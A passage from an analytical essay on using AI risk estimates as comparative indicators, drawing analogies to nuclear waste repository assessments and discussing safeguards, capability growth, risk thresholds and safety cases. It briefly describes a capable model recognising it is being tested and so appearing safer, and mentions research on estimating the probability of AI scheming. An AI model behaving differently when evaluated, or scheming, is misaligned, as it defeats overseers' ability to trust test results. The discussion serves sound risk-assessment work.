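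The analyst could instead assume that a group attacks and estimate how far it would get, which resembles the ICRP's stylised drilling cases. AI companies already do something similar. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that companies deciding which capabilities are too dangerous seem to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that is. Koessler and colleagues think this can make the rules stricter than necessary, because attackers may have no access to the model or the public may be better defended by then.

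The reason for leaving human action out is also weaker for AI, because investigators can count ransomware attacks now and interview the people who defend against them. An analyst can report the likelihood of an attempt separately from its consequences, so a reader who distrusts the estimate of how many criminals there are can still use the rest.

Attackers also adapt to safeguards, whereas thickening a repository's clay barrier doesn't cause new fractures in the rock. In the safeguard example, suppose an expert publishes a way past the novice safeguard, so that the safeguard now reduces novice success by only a tenth.

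Novice safeguard after the leak: 5.4 + 4 = 9.4

Expert safeguard: 6 + 2 = 8

The ranking has reversed. An analyst using a frozen set of attackers would never see this, because those attackers don't learn. The order would stay the same if both safeguards lost the same share of their effect, since the totals would then be 9.4 and 9.6. It can change when one safeguard is easier to get around than the other. Analysts can check for this by giving a skilled team a few weeks to defeat each safeguard, then recalculating with whatever protection is left. They can also assume that a safeguard fails completely, as in a repository what-if scenario, which brings the harm back to 10 in this example.

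AI systems can also behave differently from one test to the next. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in wording can alter a test result, and that testers may make fewer attempts or have weaker tools than later users. Tests may be even less accurate for more capable systems. If only the more capable of two models can tell that it is being tested, it may look like the safer one. Testing both models under the same conditions would not remove this error, because the error affects them differently.

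### Assumptions that go out of date within a year

A reference biosphere can serve for a whole assessment because its designers don't claim to know what will replace it. A standard set of AI-assisted attackers goes out of date much faster, because assumptions about what their tools can do soon become wrong. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. The harm may not grow as fast, since attackers also need money, targets and time.

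Rankings can also go out of date. In the ransomware model, breaking into the network is the second most likely point of failure, both for attackers without AI and for those with the AI of late 2025. For attackers whose AI can do every benchmark task, breaking in matters less compared with gaining administrator rights and moving between machines. A firm that spent its whole budget on outer defences because of the earlier ranking might later find it should have spent more inside the network.

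Part of an estimate's useful life passes before the estimate is finished. Collecting the human experts' judgements for the ransomware model took eight weeks, about half of a four-month doubling period.

Analysts can partly deal with this by giving each estimate an expiry condition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes one in its sketch of a safety case. The developer allows in advance for a year's expected gains from better tools and prompts, and for some further training. If the system improves by more than this, the developer must write a new safety case. A comparison needs a similar condition, and it should also expire when attackers gain access to a stronger system from another company.

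When analysts update their assumptions, they have to recalculate the older options. Suppose last year's model had an estimated harm of 10 under last year's assumptions, and this year's model has 12 under new ones. If the old model comes to 15 under the new assumptions, the new model's estimated harm is 20 per cent lower. Comparing 10 with 12 doesn't show which model is safer, just as SKB's lower calculated dose from chlorine-36 didn't show that its repository had improved.

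### Why a ranking cannot approve a release

The totals of 7 and 8 in the safeguard example are enough to choose between the two safeguards, but deciding whether to release the AI system also requires knowing how much harm one unit represents. Almost any useful product would be worth the risk if a unit were a thousand dollars a year, but almost none would be if it were a thousand deaths a year.

If the developer added "do not release" to the list of options, with an added harm of zero, that option would always rank first unless the system also prevented some harm. Ranking options by harm alone would therefore rule out nearly every release. To avoid this, somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefits, which requires knowing roughly how large both are.

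Percentages have the same weakness. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want limits on AI risk to use the absolute increase. The absolute increase still depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI or one in which competitors have already released similar systems. If every company took its competitors' systems as given, each could report a small increase while the total risk kept growing.

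Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to give AI developers an obvious one to adopt. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more for such an event as unacceptable. A developer using that limit would need an estimate reliable enough to distinguish 1 in 10 million from, say, 1 in 100,000. A year without such an accident would not help, because it would be almost certain at either probability.

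The same problem affects spending on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of them gave 12 per cent or more. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 per cent. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk. Somebody who starts at 12 per cent would expect it to reduce the risk by 6 percentage points, while somebody who starts at 0.38 per cent would expect a reduction of 0.19 points. Both would agree that the safeguard is better than nothing, but their estimates of its benefit would differ by a factor of about 30.

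### How much weight to give a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by using past cases, deducing it from a reliable theory, or offering a personal judgement. Insurers can use past car accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the tournament, the AI experts' high estimates and the forecasters' low estimates still differed by at least a factor of 100 after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

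They add that averaging the answers may not help, because forecasters may share a bias. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. A shared bias in election forecasts would become obvious after a few elections.

One reply is that if nobody can justify a probability of 10 per cent, nobody can justify one close to zero either, so a government can't conclude that precautions are unnecessary. It could look for policies that make sense across the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor put more of the burden of justification on those who want restrictions, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. Better forecasts would not settle whether this is right, because it is a political principle.

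Their objection applies much less to ransomware, where there are many past cases. They confine it to existential risk and public policy, and accept that forecasts may be useful to companies. But it limits the use of extinction estimates even as indicators. If forecasters have no sound basis for saying that the risk is 3 per cent, they may have no better basis for saying that a certain safeguard would halve it. The comparison still needs evidence about how the safeguard works, even if the total risk is left out.

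Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects estimates of the probability of scheming to depend heavily on priors, because known tests won't provide enough evidence to rule it out. Even with very favourable evidence, he could imagine his own estimate falling only to about 3 per cent. A developer aiming for a total existential risk of 0.25 per cent would then still need to reduce the risk twelvefold by other means. Greenblatt sees more value in evaluations that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety techniques work best. The second use is comparative and doesn't require anyone to establish that the total risk is 0.25 per cent.

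Koessler and colleagues want companies, and eventually regulators, to set a limit on risk, then use models of how harm could occur to work out which capabilities would push risk above it. Companies would test for those capabilities and rely mainly on the results, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. The risk estimate would inform the decision without settling it. If the estimate exceeded the limit, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The British advice on repositories treats a calculated risk above the constraint similarly.

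They acknowledge that, under their arrangement, the same company may produce the estimate and profit from a low result. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring and releasing a biological weapon. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the total. But somebody still has to choose the steps and combine the answers, so dividing the work makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it.

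Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still relied on capability thresholds to decide what risk was acceptable, and often left out the safety margins that the European Union's code of practice requires. These margins are meant to cover errors in testing and later improvements in a model. Without them, a company treats an uncertain measurement as exact, like a repository applicant who treats a narrow pass as decisive.

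In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases on other grounds. They object that these cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers, they write, justify safety by the decisions they made throughout the design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to identify hazards before training begins and keep updating the safety case until the system is retired.

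This criticism also matters for indicators, because an indicator is most useful while developers can still change the design. Repository designers compare containers and backfills before they build. If AI developers make their first estimate after training, it is too late to compare different training data or methods, and they can only choose between safeguards or decide not to release the model.

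Feakins and colleagues also answer Greenblatt's complaint that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it distorts how developers think about the evidence. They agree that a safety case written to confirm a decision is worthless, but reply that developers writing a proper one collect evidence about risks throughout development. This is more convincing as a description of good practice than as evidence that AI companies would follow it. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases, which engineers developed for mature technologies, suit systems whose hazards change quickly and may still be unknown.

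Putting numbers on a safety case doesn't remove these doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that an AI system was not capable enough to help with cyber-attacks. They report that this was difficult, but that trying to do it could improve the safety case. The benefit came from examining the argument, and a reader could gain it without trusting the final percentage.

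### When an AI estimate can serve as an indicator

Analysts who offer an AI risk estimate as a comparative indicator should write down their assumptions about the attackers, the defences and access to the system before seeing the results, and apply the same assumptions to every option. They also need a credible causal path from what they measure to the harm. Navarro argues that a regulator who calls a repository dose an indicator must still explain how it relates to future exposure. Similarly, a hacking benchmark needs some connection to real break-ins before anyone uses it to choose a safeguard.

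The ranking should also hold over the plausible range of the inputs that differ between the options. Analysts can report the point at which the ranking would reverse, such as 4 units of novice harm in the safeguard example. They should try to defeat each safeguard, set an expiry condition, and check the estimate against events where possible. Two existing kinds of estimate meet these conditions to very different degrees.

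| Condition | Ransomware model | Forecasts of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same stated assumptions for every option | Mostly, if the same experts supply all the estimates | No; each forecaster reasons about different events |
| Causal path from measurement to harm | Set out step by step, but some benchmarks fit their steps poorly | No agreed model |
| Ranking holds over the plausible inputs | Uncertain where results depend on the choice of experts | Rarely possible to test |
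| Allowance for adaptation | None for defenders, who stay the same | Left to each forecaster |
| Up to date | Uses the AI of October 2025 | The tournament took place in late 2022 |
| Comparison with events | Possible every year | Impossible for extinction itself |

The ransomware model is close enough to a comparative indicator to help with limited questions, such as which stage of an attack deserves more study. Before a company used it to choose an expensive safeguard, somebody would need to update it and include how defenders would respond. The extinction forecasts record what informed people believe, which may be worth knowing, but they lack the fixed assumptions needed for comparison.

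Some uses don't meet these conditions even when the estimate is good. A company can't justify a release by showing that its new model ranks as safer than the last one, because both may be too dangerous. A buyer also can't compare the published figures of two companies that assumed different attackers. Comparing a cyber risk with a biological one is unreliable if the two estimates are based on different kinds of evidence. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk or divide a budget between them.

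AI analysts may have relevant data within a year, so they also can't defend an inaccurate estimate by calling it an indicator. The ransomware model implies that one kind of group, working without AI, carries out about 128 successful attacks a year. If investigators counted 1,000 under the same conditions, the analysts would have to correct the model and recalculate any ranking based on it.
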